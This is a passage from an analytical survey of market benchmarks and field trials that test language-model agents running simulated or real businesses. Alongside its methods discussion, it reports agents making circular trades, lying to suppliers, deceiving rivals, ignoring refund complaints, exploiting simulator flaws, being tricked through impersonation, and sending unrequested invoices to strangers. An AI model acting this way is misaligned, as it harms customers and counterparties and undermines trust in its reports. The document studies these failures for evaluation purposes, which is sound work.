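*ERPBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether the choice of rivals changes the ranking of language models. ERP stands for enterprise resource planning, the software that companies use to coordinate production, stock and finance. The benchmark simulates a cereal manufacturer that sells 12 products through three channels. In each of six rounds of 30 simulated days, the agent sets prices and decides how much to produce, what materials to buy, how to divide its marketing and whether to take financial actions such as investing. Its score is the company's estimated value at the end.

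Six models each faced the same 100 problems in two settings. In one, each model competed against five scripted firms, whose policies ranged from conservative to aggressive. In the other, all six models competed in the same market. Each problem had the same starting conditions and seed in both settings. The table gives the average company value, in millions, and the average rank among the six models, where 1 is best.

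| Model | Value, scripted rivals | Rank | Value, shared market | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 252.3 | 1.67 | 234.7 | 2.36 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 205.9 | 3.27 | 187.1 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 169.4 | 3.51 | 264.0 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 186.4 | 3.87 | 194.8 | 3.91 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 181.3 | 4.10 | 188.2 | 4.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 176.8 | 4.58 | 174.0 | 4.68 |

DeepSeek led against scripted rivals, while Gemini led in the shared market. The same model won in both settings on only 21 of the 100 problems, compared with about 17 expected if both winners were picked at random. The rank correlation between the two settings averaged 0.18 across problems. A firm that chose its agent from the scripted test would have picked DeepSeek, but Gemini won in the shared market on 35 of the problems that DeepSeek won against the scripts.

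The six models' average company value was about 6% higher in the shared market than against the scripts, so overall the other models were not tougher opponents.

Most of the change in the overall ranking comes from Gemini. The other five models have the same order by average rank in both settings, except that Qwen and GPT-5.5 trade places. Even with Gemini included, the average ranks in the two settings have a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.18 for individual problems.

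Chance could explain much of that gap. Zhang and colleagues ran each model only once per problem in each setting, so luck could easily change the winner of a single problem. Averages over 100 problems are more stable. Two runs against the same scripts might also have produced different winners on many problems. Repeating the scripted test would show how often the winner changes when the rivals stay the same, and only changes beyond that rate would be evidence that the rivals matter.

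Gemini's average gain of 94.5 million (95% confidence interval: 79 to 110 million) is too large for this explanation. But Gemini itself may also have differed between the settings. Zhang and colleagues accessed the models through online services, and they warn that a provider may change a model or send requests to a different version under the same name. They tested only one service configuration, so they cannot rule out such a change.

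Gemini's results against the scripts were also uneven. It had the third-best average rank but the lowest average company value, and it came last on 22% of the problems, though it never came last in the shared market. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Gemini is good at responding to competitors and DeepSeek at planning against stable ones, but they leave the mechanism to future work. Technical failures could also explain Gemini's results. When a model's output was missing or malformed, the software used a default decision instead, which happened 275 times in the logged runs. If many of those were in Gemini's runs against the scripts, its low average there would be weak evidence of its skill.

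With only six rounds, an agent can respond to its rivals' earlier decisions at most five times, which leaves little time for a long price war or for trust to develop. The shared market also had only one line-up of models, so Gemini might lose its lead if another model replaced DeepSeek, just as $2.80 stopped being the best price when more juice shops charged $2.55.

ERPBench still tests the effect of changing rivals better than the other market benchmarks, because it changes the competitors while keeping the problems the same. Replacing the scripted firms with language models one at a time, and running each line-up several times, would show whether Gemini's advantage grows with the number of AI rivals or depends on one particular opponent.

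## What to score besides profit

ERPBench ranks agents by the value of their company, and most other market benchmarks rank them by profit or final cash. These measures suit a firm that wants an agent to make money, but they don't show how the agent made it. If one of the original juice shops hands its pricing to an AI agent and its profit rises from $71.10 a day to $80, the agent may have found a better strategy. Or the weather may have been hot that week, the rival may have forgotten to restock, or the agent and the rival may have agreed to charge $3.

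CoffeeBench, in which the model under test runs a coffee roaster, shows how large these influences can be. Luck alone made the profit of the program with fixed rules vary widely, with an average of $3,163 over three runs and a standard deviation of $3,475. Weak competitors also inflate profit. When Sugiura and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the weaker Qwen3.8-Flash in the other five firms, GPT-6 Astra's average profit in 30-day runs rose from $3,046 to $7,437.

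Some profit comes at the expense of other firms. Sonnet 5.5 earned more as a roaster than GPT-6 Astra did, but the six firms together earned about $44,000 in Sonnet's runs and $54,300 in GPT-6 Astra's. Sugiura and colleagues describe Sonnet's lead as largely a transfer from the farmers. Misconduct can also raise profit, as GPT-6 Astra's circular trades did.

### Six other measures

| Measure | What it captures | What researchers need |
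|---|---|---|
| Regret | Profit an agent missed, compared with the best known strategy | A strong strategy for the same market and rivals |
| Exploitability | How much the best possible opponent could gain against a strategy, compared with equilibrium play | The equilibrium and the best reply to the strategy |
| Consumer surplus | The most that buyers would have paid, minus what they did pay | The value of each product to buyers |
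| Market concentration | How far a few firms dominate sales | Every firm's sales |
| Externality | The effect of one agent's presence on the results of others | A second run with a reference policy in the agent's place |
| Conduct counts | How often an agent lied, fixed prices or broke agreements | A definition of each violation and a full record |

A benchmark could also use the profit index from the pricing experiments, but the index requires the competitive and monopoly profits, which are hard to calculate in a complicated market.

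An agent's regret depends heavily on which profit the agent's own is compared with. Sugiura and colleagues estimate that a CoffeeBench roaster could earn about $33,400 if farmers sold at cost, nothing spoiled and customers bought everything on offer. Sonnet's average of $15,925 is about $17,500 below that estimate but only $3,100 below Sonnet's own best run. The estimate is too demanding, because no farmer would agree to sell at cost. The best run may owe something to luck, and may still have earned far less than the best possible strategy would.

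Subtracting the same figure from every agent's profit leaves the ranking unchanged. Regret is more useful for combining results from easy and hard markets, or for judging how much agents could still improve.

### Why exploitability is hard to measure in a market

Suppose a juice shop always charges $3. The best possible rival charges $2.50 and earns $90 a day, which is $18.90 more than it would earn in equilibrium. The shop's exploitability is therefore $18.90. A shop that always charges $2.33 has an exploitability of zero.

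*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related formula for all *n* players at once:

$$e(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{\pi_i'}u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\right]$$

Here π is the set of strategies in use, π₋ᵢ is everyone's strategy except player *i*'s, and *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected payoff. The formula averages what each player could gain by changing only its own strategy. If both shops charge $3, each could earn $90 instead of $80, so the result is $10. The average is zero only in a Nash equilibrium. The paper recommends this kind of measure because an agent that does well against fixed opponents may itself be easy to exploit.

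A computer can find the best reply to a juice shop by trying every price. In somewhat larger games with hidden information, the paper computes the exact best reply with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best option under constraints. But a reply in CoffeeBench is a plan for 90 days of offers, payments and messages, and no method can search all such plans.

*Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes two substitutes. Researchers can search a restricted set of replies, or train a learning program to beat the agent while the agent's strategy stays fixed. Either method gives a lower bound on the best possible gain, because the opponent it finds may not be the strongest one. Against the shop that always charges $3, a search that tries only $2.33 finds a gain of $17.80, slightly below the maximum of $18.90. In a large market the shortfall could be much bigger, and a poor search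 may find no gain even when one exists.

The same paper suggests recording how much training an opponent needs to exploit an agent, because two equally exploitable agents may differ in how hard their weaknesses are to find. This would be expensive for language models. A CoffeeBench run costs an average of $124 in model fees, so 10,000 practice runs would cost $1.24 million.

Even an exact exploitability figure would be an odd way to rank firms, because two shops that always charge $2.33 have zero exploitability but earn less than two shops that always charge $3. Exploitability is more useful as a warning about what a clever competitor could do.

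### What happens to buyers

A ranking by profit counts a price increase as an improvement even when buyers lose more than sellers gain. When both juice shops raise their price from $2.33 to $3, their combined profit rises by $17.80 a day. Their customers pay $53.30 more for the 80 bottles they still buy and lose about $8.90 of surplus on the 27 bottles they no longer buy. The buyers' total loss is $62.20 a day, about three and a half times what the shops gain.

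Researchers can calculate this loss if they wrote the demand rule themselves. With logit demand, a consumer's average surplus is μ times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the market-share formula. In the earlier example with two products of quality 2, this surplus is 69 cents per consumer when both cost $1.50 and 78 cents when both cost $1.40. *Magentic Marketplace* also scores buyers' gains, but most of the benchmarks in which firms compete for a year or more do not.

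Market concentration is easier to measure, because it requires only sales data. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, two equal firms score 5,000 and eight equal firms score 1,250.

*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) used this index in a simulated market for AI systems that answer factual questions. Ten users chose among six systems and came to prefer those that had answered them correctly. Halfway through, a seventh system joined. The index rose from 1,941 to 2,430 when the newcomer was Qwen3, the most accurate of the seven, and from 3,177 to 3,789 when it was DeepSeek V3.2, which was less accurate.

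Neither comparison shows that new competitors increase concentration, because neither included a run without a newcomer. The users were still learning which systems were good, so the index might have risen anyway. Qwen3's success also helped users, because it answered more questions correctly. The index can miss harm too, since the two juice shops score 5,000 whether they both charge $2.33 or $3.

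### Counting misconduct

A count of violations depends on the threshold researchers choose. Sugiura and colleagues count a circular trade as inflated only if a price is more than 1.5 times the most that consumers would pay, so two firms could swap coffee at prices just below that limit without adding to the count. Researchers also need a denominator for the count, as they do for the broken truces in Vending-Bench Arena.

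Rare misconduct is hard to rule out from a few runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took part in no inflated trades in three runs with a revenue target, but an agent that joined such trades in 63% of runs would have a 5% chance of joining none in three. Sugiura and colleagues therefore treat their counts as tendencies rather than rates.

Listing violations next to profit lets a firm reading the leaderboard see both. If the benchmark instead subtracted a penalty from profit for each violation, an agent that broke ten agreements could still finish first by earning enough, and the firm would not know it had broken them.

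### Replacing one firm at a time

To measure an externality, researchers need to know what would have happened without the agent, so observing a single market is not enough. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) ran each market a second time with a reference policy in the agent's place. The benchmark resembles CEO-Bench, in which one agent runs a company for 500 days, except that in *CEO Arena* eight agents compete for the same customers.

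Each company starts with $500,000 in cash and sells the same three products. The market has 690 potential purchases a day before seasonal and other changes, and a logit demand model determines what customers buy. Once a week, the agents set prices, stock targets and budgets for advertising, product development and customer support. They can also expand capacity, pay for market research and bid for large orders. They cannot see one another's accounts or message one another. The agents' conversation history disappears every week, so they have to keep notes.

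The score is final cash plus the liquidation value of stock, minus the company's starting value of $516,000. Unfinished projects and spare capacity add nothing to the score, so an agent should stop investing well before the end.

The reference policy, Rule CEO, is a program that keeps the initial prices, restocks to fixed levels and spends $175 a day on development, advertising, reliability and support. In the main experiment, Yan and colleagues ran one market with all eight language models and eight more in which Rule CEO replaced one of them. They ran each market with three seeds, for 27 runs in total. The other seven models kept their companies but could adapt to the replacement.

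The comparison separates two effects:

$$\text{market difference}=\text{private difference}+\text{effect on others}$$

The private difference is the agent's score minus Rule CEO's score in the same company. The effect on others is the change in the other seven companies' combined score.

In the juice shop example, suppose shop A's reference policy charges $2.33 and shop B charges the same, so each earns $71.10. An agent then takes over A and charges $3. B adapts by charging $2.50, so A earns $60 and B earns $90. The private difference is −$11.10, the effect on others is $18.90 and the market difference is $7.80.

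The company gained $131,600 from having GPT-5.6 Sol in charge, but its competitors lost $221,200, for a net loss of about $89,700 (calculated before rounding). With GPT-6 Astra in charge, the company gained $116,400 and its competitors gained $350,300, for a total gain of $466,700. The differences in the table are three-seed averages in thousands of dollars, while the average score covers all 24 of each agent's results.

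| Agent | Average score | Private difference | Effect on others | Market difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 116.9 | 116.4 | 350.3 | 466.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.4 | 131.6 | −221.2 | −89.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.0 | 23.3 | 133.6 | 156.9 |
| Rule CEO | −47.3 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −114.5 | 13.6 | −97.8 | −84.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −119.8 | −53.1 | 108.9 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159.3 | −55.0 | −518.3 | −573.3 |
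| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314.4 | −327.0 | −131.1 | −458.1 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −434.9 | −460.2 | −179.7 | −639.9 |

Astra ranks only slightly ahead of Sol by average score, but Sol ranks ahead by private difference. Their estimated effects on competitors have opposite signs.

Rule CEO finished ahead of five of the eight models, but the comparison favored it. Yan and colleagues had chosen it as the best of 24 versions in a separate search, while the models entered the market without practice. Some of the models also made disastrous mistakes. On day 35 of one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro set its daily spending on development and advertising to a total of $138,450. Its company went bankrupt three days later, before its next chance to change the budget.

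### How far to trust the externalities

It is uncertain whether Sol harms its competitors. Its effect on them was −$333,000, $197,000 and −$528,000 with the three seeds, and the average is only about one standard error below zero. Astra's effect was positive with all three seeds, but Yan and colleagues also ran the first seed twice more. For the three runs with that seed, the individual results they publish add up to $366,000, −$168,000 and $313,000.

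The results also depend on the reference policy. For the first seed, Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison using a firm that never changed its initial settings instead of Rule CEO. The market difference kept the same sign for seven of the eight models, which they take as support for their overall findings, but the effect on others kept its sign for only five. Astra helped its competitors by $170,000 compared with Rule CEO but harmed them by $152,000 compared with the inactive firm. Sol harmed them by more than $330,000 in both comparisons. An externality is relative to whatever would have replaced the agent, so a firm deciding between two agents should compare them with each other.

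The study also estimated the effect of each model on each of the others, 56 effects in all. Only four were fairly stable, meaning that the average over five comparisons was larger than the standard deviation. One was Sol's harm to Claude Sonnet 5, which spent more on development and innovation when Sol was in the market. But if all 56 effects were noise, about five would pass this test by chance. That figure is rough because the comparisons share some runs, but there is still little reason to rely on the estimate for any particular pair.

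Astra's positive effect on its competitors came from lower spending. Compared with the Rule CEO markets, their revenue fell by an average of $437,000, but their spending fell by $793,000. Yan and colleagues suggest that competitors adjusted their spending more favourably when Astra was present. Many of these companies were losing money, so spending less could improve their score even as they sold less. Better-run competitors would have less waste to cut, so Astra might not help them.

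Above all, CEO Arena does not measure buyers' welfare. The market difference adds up only the companies' scores. In the juice example, the shops together gained $7.80 a day when A charged $3, but their customers lost $37.20. Astra's $466,700 could involve a similar loss to customers. It could also result from buying less unwanted stock, which need not hurt them, or from cutting product development and support, which probably would.

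Researchers should be able to use CEO Arena's demand rule to estimate buyers' surplus from the existing records, with some allowance for products that sold out. They would first have to decide whether advertising makes a product more valuable to customers, because the rule models only its effect on how likely they are to buy.

### How many runs a ranking needs

In CoffeeBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by $1,556 on average. Each model had three runs, with standard deviations of $3,541 for Sonnet and $773 for Astra. The standard error of the difference is

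$$\sqrt{\frac{3541^2+773^2}{3}}\approx 2090$$

The difference is smaller than its standard error, so the results do not establish which model is better.

A common standard is to run enough tests for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If the true difference is $1,556, each model needs about

$$n=7.85\times\frac{3541^2+773^2}{1556^2}\approx 43$$

runs. At $124 a run, the 86 runs would cost about $10,700. If the true difference were half as large, the experiment would need four times as many runs and cost about $42,000.

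These estimates depend on standard deviations that are unreliable because they come from only three runs. Sugiura and colleagues also tested the models with different software connecting them to the simulation. Sonnet led again, this time by $1,523, but Astra's standard deviation was $3,186 instead of $773. Based on those figures, each model would need 80 runs, at a total cost of nearly $20,000.

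It takes fewer runs to establish a larger gap, but more runs do not remove every doubt. Sonnet led third-placed Claude Opus 5.5 by $10,348, nearly five standard errors. With the other software, Opus averaged $12,194 instead of $5,577, and its gap to Sonnet shrank to about one standard error. A hundred more runs with the original software would have measured the first gap more precisely but would not have shown how much it depended on the software. In shorter tests where the models ran a retailer, Astra earned $8,367 and Sonnet $6,975, so a company might learn more by testing the models on another job than by settling their ranking as roasters.

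Researchers can afford more runs by using a cheaper model for the competing firms. Replacing Sonnet with Qwen3.8-Flash in the other five firms did not change the ranking of the five models that Sugiura and colleagues tested, although profits were higher. Researchers can also give more runs to the agents whose results vary most.

Measuring externalities takes more tokens than measuring profit, because each comparison requires a second market. The 53 runs in the CEO Arena study used about 8.25 billion tokens, or 156 million per run. If Sol's true effect on its competitors is −$221,000 and varies between seeds as much as it did in the main experiment, confirming it to the same standard would take about 23 seeds. Those 46 runs would use 7.2 billion tokens and cost $7,200 at an assumed price of $1 per million. The run without Rule CEO can serve all eight models' comparisons, so testing every model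 takes nine runs per seed. With 23 seeds, this would require 207 runs and about 32 billion tokens, nearly four times what the whole study used.

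## Whether a simulated market tells us about real ones

Even a precise ranking of models in CoffeeBench would not show which model a real coffee company should use. The degree to which a result holds in real markets is called its external validity, and designers of market benchmarks usually defend it by calling their simulation realistic. That word can mean three things:

- Realistic inputs: the products, costs and demand come from real data.
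- Realistic patterns: the simulated market as a whole behaves as real markets are known to, for example in how widely prices differ or how often firms fail.
- Transfer: agents that earn more in the simulation also earn more in real trade, and agents that lie or fix prices in one also do so in the other.

A firm choosing an agent needs transfer. Realistic inputs and patterns make transfer more plausible, but they don't guarantee it.

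### What real data leaves open

Suppose a researcher models the original juice shops on two real ones. Juice costs each shop $1 a bottle, both charge $2.33, and each sells 53 bottles a day. The demand rule from the earlier examples fits these facts, but so does this one:

$$q = 76.7 - 20 \times \text{own price} + 10 \times \text{rival's price}$$

If one shop raises its price to $3 and the other stays at $2.33, the first shop loses $17.80 a day under the original rule and gains $8.90 under the new one. Sales at a single pair of prices are not enough to tell which rule is right, yet whether an agent that raises prices scores well depends on the rule. Sales from days with other prices would help, but shops may charge more on hot days, when people buy more juice anyway.

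Realistic patterns can also mislead. In 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran double auctions with programs that bid at random but never at a loss. The programs achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, as people do in such auctions. The auction's rules were enough to produce this pattern, so a simulation can reproduce it even if its traders behave nothing like people.

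We learn more when a simulation lacks a pattern found among human traders. When Struski and colleagues put GPT-5.4 in Vernon Smith's auction, it completed far fewer trades than people had, so it would be a poor substitute for human traders in a simulation.

A crude simulation can still rank agents correctly, as a matrix game might, so only a comparison with real trade can establish transfer.

### A shop stocked from Alibaba.com

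Pan, Lian and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, built the market in *Business Arena* (2026) largely from real data. One agent runs a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses in several countries. It starts with $80,000 and trades for 30 simulated days. It can choose from 965 offers by 831 suppliers, based on Alibaba.com listings. Tariffs come from a World Bank database, with sudden changes modelled on those between the United States and China. Seasonal demand follows official retail statistics from the United States, Europe and China.

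The designers invented other parts of the market. They fit a year of festivals into 30 days, so Black Friday and Christmas fall about two days apart. A shop can liquidate unsold stock at any time for 85% of what it paid, which few real merchants could count on. Pan and colleagues also adjusted the Google Trends data that agents see so that it correlates with the simulation's hidden demand, whereas real sellers can't be sure that search trends will predict sales.

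The competitors in Business Arena are 60 scripted sellers that follow fixed rules every day. One type charges 95% of the median competitor's price, and another never changes its prices. A third charges 2% more than the average of the three cheapest competitors. If one of those three raises its price by $3 and stays among the cheapest, this seller raises its own by $1.02. An agent could learn to influence such a competitor's prices, but it could not learn how a real competitor would react to that attempt. Business Arena therefore tests how well an agent runs a shop in a changing market, but provides much less evidence about strategy against intelligent rivals.

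Fifteen models each ran the shop ten times. Their average final worth ranged from $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5, and 51% of all runs lost money. Only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 kept at least their starting capital in every run.

Much of this ninefold gap comes from fines. Each sale without a required permit costs the shop $500 or 15% of the order, whichever is higher. The second violation costs twice that amount, the third three times, and so on up to a maximum of five times. Ten violations on small orders therefore cost $20,000. The tariffs have an official source, but the fines appear to be the designers' own choice. The table adds the fines back for the top three and bottom six models, in thousands of dollars.

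| Model | Final worth | Fines | Final worth plus fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 188.5 | 2.9 | 191.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 168.9 | under 0.1 | 168.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 164.2 | 0 | 164.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 55.7 | 18.4 | 74.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.5 | 22.4 | 74.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 48.0 | 25.0 | 73.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 43.1 | 23.0 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.8 | 39.7 | 80.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 20.9 | 51.8 | 72.6 |

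Without the fines, the best model would have finished with about three times as much as the worst, and DeepSeek would have risen from 14th to 10th. This is a rough estimate, because the shops would also have had more cash to invest. The order of the top nine would not have changed. A firm that checks permits itself could therefore trust the top of this ranking more than the bottom.

The order within the top three is also uncertain because Gemini led GPT-5.6 Sol by $19,600, less than the standard error of about $25,800. All 150 runs used the same seed, so they cannot show whether the ranking would hold in a market with different events.

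Pan and colleagues also wrote programs that ran the shop using only information available to the models. The best one finished with $436,195, more than twice Gemini's average. It bought 52 different products, compared with seven for Gemini, and kept reinvesting its profits. But Pan and colleagues had also designed the market, and four of the six programs whose results they list earned less than Gemini. The top figure shows that much more profit was possible, but not what a human merchant would earn, because no person ran the shop.

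### Agents that exploit the simulator

A high score is misleading if an agent earned it through a flaw in the simulation. Pan and colleagues checked for this with what they call mechanism ablations. They changed the policy running the shop and left the market intact, whereas an ablation usually removes part of the system. For each of nine parts of the business, they compared a sensible policy with policies that neglected or misused that part. The table gives the average final worth for five of the nine.

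| Decision | Sensible policy | Neglect | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing products | $144,069 | $65,816 (bulk buying without evidence) | $80,433 (only the cheapest products) |
| Setting prices | $144,069 | $35,697 (prices close to cost) | $93,806 (extreme markup) |
| Reacting to market events | $115,791 | $91,883 (ignoring them) | $109,183 (believing every rumour) |
| Reacting to incidents | $106,693 | $103,106 (ignoring them) | $74,264 (chasing harmful signals) |
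| Using supplier relationships | $104,904 | $105,382 (no preferred suppliers) | $88,462 (chasing discounts) |

Choosing products and setting prices carefully clearly pays. Reacting to incidents makes little difference, and a shop that ignored supplier relationships did slightly better than one that used them sensibly. A merchant who is good at building such relationships would gain little from that skill in this market.

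The test rules out several obvious shortcuts, but its designers could try only those they had thought of. In other markets, participants found flaws that the designers had missed. The learning algorithms that Schlechtinger and colleagues tested exploited the demand rule to earn more than a monopoly should. The organisers of the Trading Agent Competition had to rewrite their rules after teams found ways to block one another's orders.

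Some exploits, such as GPT-6 Astra's circular trades in CoffeeBench, would also work outside the simulation, so they are a reason to worry about the agent as well as the simulator. By contrast, the high profits in Schlechtinger and colleagues' market would probably disappear if buyers could switch to the cheapest seller.

A useful further test would be to rerun the same models without fines, festivals or the guaranteed 85% for unsold stock, to see which parts of the market the ranking depends on. If removing one invented rule changed the ranking completely, the ranking would be unlikely to carry over to a real shop.

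### Real prices and small trades

Live trading contests use the current prices of stocks, cryptocurrencies or bets, so nobody has to invent a demand rule. They also prevent a model from relying on information about the past in its training data. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* points out that if a current model were tested on the prices of March 2020, its training data would already include how the month turned out.

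Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season of Alpha Arena, the start-up's trading contest. Six models each had $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Every two or three minutes, they received prices and their own account data, but no news, and chose whether to trade. Nof1 used real money because practice trading leaves out some of the difficulties of filling orders and the risk of trading against better-informed traders.

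Partway through the season, two models had more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (2025), an independent analysis, simulated random trading in the same assets and found that about 10% of runs did as well as the leading model. If six traders each had an independent 10% chance of doing that well, at least one would do so 47% of the time. By the end, four of the six models had lost money, and none had clearly outperformed random trading.

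Results were little better in later contests. Business Standard reports that eight models traded American technology stocks in four two-week versions of Alpha Arena, made a profit in only six of the 32 results, and lost about a third of their capital overall. Two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck, and Nof1 acknowledged similar limits in its first season.

More time would not make these contests a test of strategic interaction, because the trades are too small to affect prices. Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, ran 21 models for 50 days on live prices of 15 American stocks and ten prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The trades themselves were simulated. The value of an agent's holdings on the next step is

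$$v_{t+1}=\sum_i q_{t,i}\,p_{t+1,i}$$

Here *q* is how much of each asset the agent holds and *p* is the asset's next price. The agent chooses *q*, but its choice doesn't change *p*. Yu and colleagues justify this assumption by choosing heavily traded assets, whose prices one small investor would barely affect.

If a researcher replaced one model with another, as in CEO Arena, the other models' results would stay the same. In one of the later Alpha Arena contests, models were told how their rivals were performing, but they still could not take a rival's customers or start a price war. A live contest is therefore a good test for an agent that will invest small sums, but it cannot test one that will set prices for a large retailer.

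Results also vary between real markets. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to bet on Kalshi, a prediction market. The models lost an average of 22.6% there over 57 days, but only 1.1% over four weeks on Polymarket, a similar exchange. Besides trading for less time on Polymarket, the models could search the whole exchange for bets instead of choosing from a fixed selection, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the exchange. Still, the difference is a reason to ask which market a simulation resembles, since good results on one exchange may not carry over to another.

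Results also depend on the agent framework, the software around the model. *When Agents Trade* (2025) tested several frameworks in live stock and cryptocurrency markets and found that the choice of framework affected results more than the choice of model. Nof1 found that apparently trivial changes to the prompt could change how models traded. A simulation that ranks models correctly with one framework might therefore rank them incorrectly for a firm that uses another.

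### Orders that move prices

Large traders affect prices. Many exchanges keep a limit order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Suppose the book contains offers to sell 100 shares at $10, another 100 at $10.05 and 200 at $10.20. An agent that buys ten shares pays $10 each, and the lowest asking price stays at $10. An agent that buys 300 pays $3,025, and the lowest asking price rises to $10.20. LiveTradeBench would charge the second agent $3,000 and leave the price unchanged.

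Other traders may notice the price jump, guess that someone is buying heavily and raise their own prices. The agent might do better by splitting its order into small pieces over the day. It has no reason to learn this in a test where its orders never affect the price.

ABIDES, a stock exchange simulator released in 2019, and BSE, the simulated exchange mentioned earlier, both include an order book of this kind. An agent's orders change the book, and other simulated traders can respond. But people have to write or train those traders, so the market's response is only as realistic as the traders are. Replaying recorded orders from a real exchange would avoid the need to invent traders, but the recorded orders would not change in response to the agent's.

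Researchers therefore have to choose between real prices, which don't change in response to the agent, and simulated prices, which do. Simulated prices are more useful for the strategic questions in this field, provided researchers repeat the test with several kinds of simulated trader.

### Agents that recognise a simulation

An agent may also behave differently because it detects that the market is simulated. Designers often make little effort to hide this. In Business Arena, for example, the agent moves to the next day by calling a tool named "end_round".

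The models in the July 2026 round of Vending-Bench Arena knew they were in a simulation but still deceived one another, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), a trade-press account. Claude Opus 5 also lied to suppliers about better offers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

The July round shows that knowing about a simulation does not reliably make models honest, but it cannot show whether that knowledge changed their behaviour, because it had no comparison group that believed the market was real. A model may lie more than it would to a real supplier if it treats the market as a game, or less if it suspects someone is testing its honesty.

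Business Arena could help separate these effects because it can save a run and restart it from the same point, with the model's messages, its files and the market intact. Researchers could continue one copy with tools and documents that describe a real shop, and tell another copy plainly that the shop is simulated. If the second copy made more false claims, simulated runs would overstate the agent's dishonesty. Some models might change their behavior more than others, so even a ranking of models by conduct might not hold in real trade.

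### AI-run businesses with real customers

Field trials let an agent deal with real customers and money. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first month, partly because the model gave discounts to employees who asked for them. It did better in a second phase, with newer models and stricter procedures.

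Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents based on six models chose the products, prices and suppliers, and took requests from customers in a chat channel. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods by August 2025. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in to help.

The agents often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One, based on Claude Sonnet 4, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him use the credit to pay the $1,000. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent cancelled orders from that promotion after someone asked whether it was financially viable.

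This is almost the opposite of what Claude Opus 5 did in the simulated market, where it ignored refund complaints. The difference could come from the setting, because persistent customers in a chat channel are harder to ignore. It could equally come from the models, which were released about a year apart. Running both models in both settings would separate the two explanations.

Customers in the office trials also tried to trick the agents, often several times a day at each location. Some copied an employee's chat profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, though a person had to approve purchases and nobody placed the order. Andon Labs accepts that so many tricks may make the trial less realistic, and says it might move to less hostile settings if models become aware that their situation is unusual. The tricks probably made the agents look worse than they would in an ordinary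 office, while help from staff made them look better.

In Project Deal and Project Swap, agents traded real belongings between colleagues who had already agreed to take part. An agent starting a business also has to find customers. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a more recent trial that tested this. The start-up ran the experiment itself and published its report with the full records in September 2026. Seven models each received $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours, with instructions to make as much money as possible.

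None of the agents earned anything from a customer. Together they spent about $360 of their $2,100, and the start-up paid about $2,800 more in model fees. They sent 2,797 emails, and their websites attracted 11 genuine visitors. Most of the agents chose to be inactive most of the time, and one stayed inactive for more than 40 hours in a row.

When email providers began blocking Qwen 3.8's messages, it sent 50 invoices worth $12,350 to people who had not ordered anything. The model considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 emailed people who had posted in a thread for job seekers and sent unrequested invoices worth $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices.

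This weakens the argument that agents misbehave only because they treat a simulation as a game. The invoices went to real people, and nothing in the published instruction suggested a game. But the models may still have treated the trial as a test, and sending an unrequested invoice is a different offence from breaking a price agreement. The trial is better evidence that agents can misbehave in real trade than that any simulation can predict which models will do so.

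### Comparing simulated and real rankings

GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both Business Arena and the Bottleneck Labs trial. In the simulation, it more than doubled its money on average and never ended a run at a loss. In the real-world trial, it offered to improve websites, sent 20 messages and received no replies.

Business Arena supplies buyers who are already looking for products, while the real business had three days to attract buyers' attention. Sol's success in the simulation might carry over to an established shop that already has customers, but the real trial did not test this.

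None of these studies directly compares how models rank in simulated and real markets. None of the seven models in the Bottleneck Labs trial had any revenue, so they cannot be ranked by sales. Pan and colleagues tested their models only in simulation. Andon Labs has tested agents in simulations and in real offices, but its report on the vending machines does not rank the models. In Prediction Arena, some models traded with real money and others with simulated money, but the two groups contained different models and the simulated trading lasted only three days.

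Andon Labs could make the comparison by rotating each model through the same machines for several weeks at a time, so that no model benefits from being in the busiest office. It could then compare the models' profits with their Vending-Bench scores. With only six models, the two rankings would have to agree almost exactly, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, for the agreement to be unlikely to be due to chance. Staff would also have to give every model the same amount of help, or the profit ranking might partly reflect which models they helped most.
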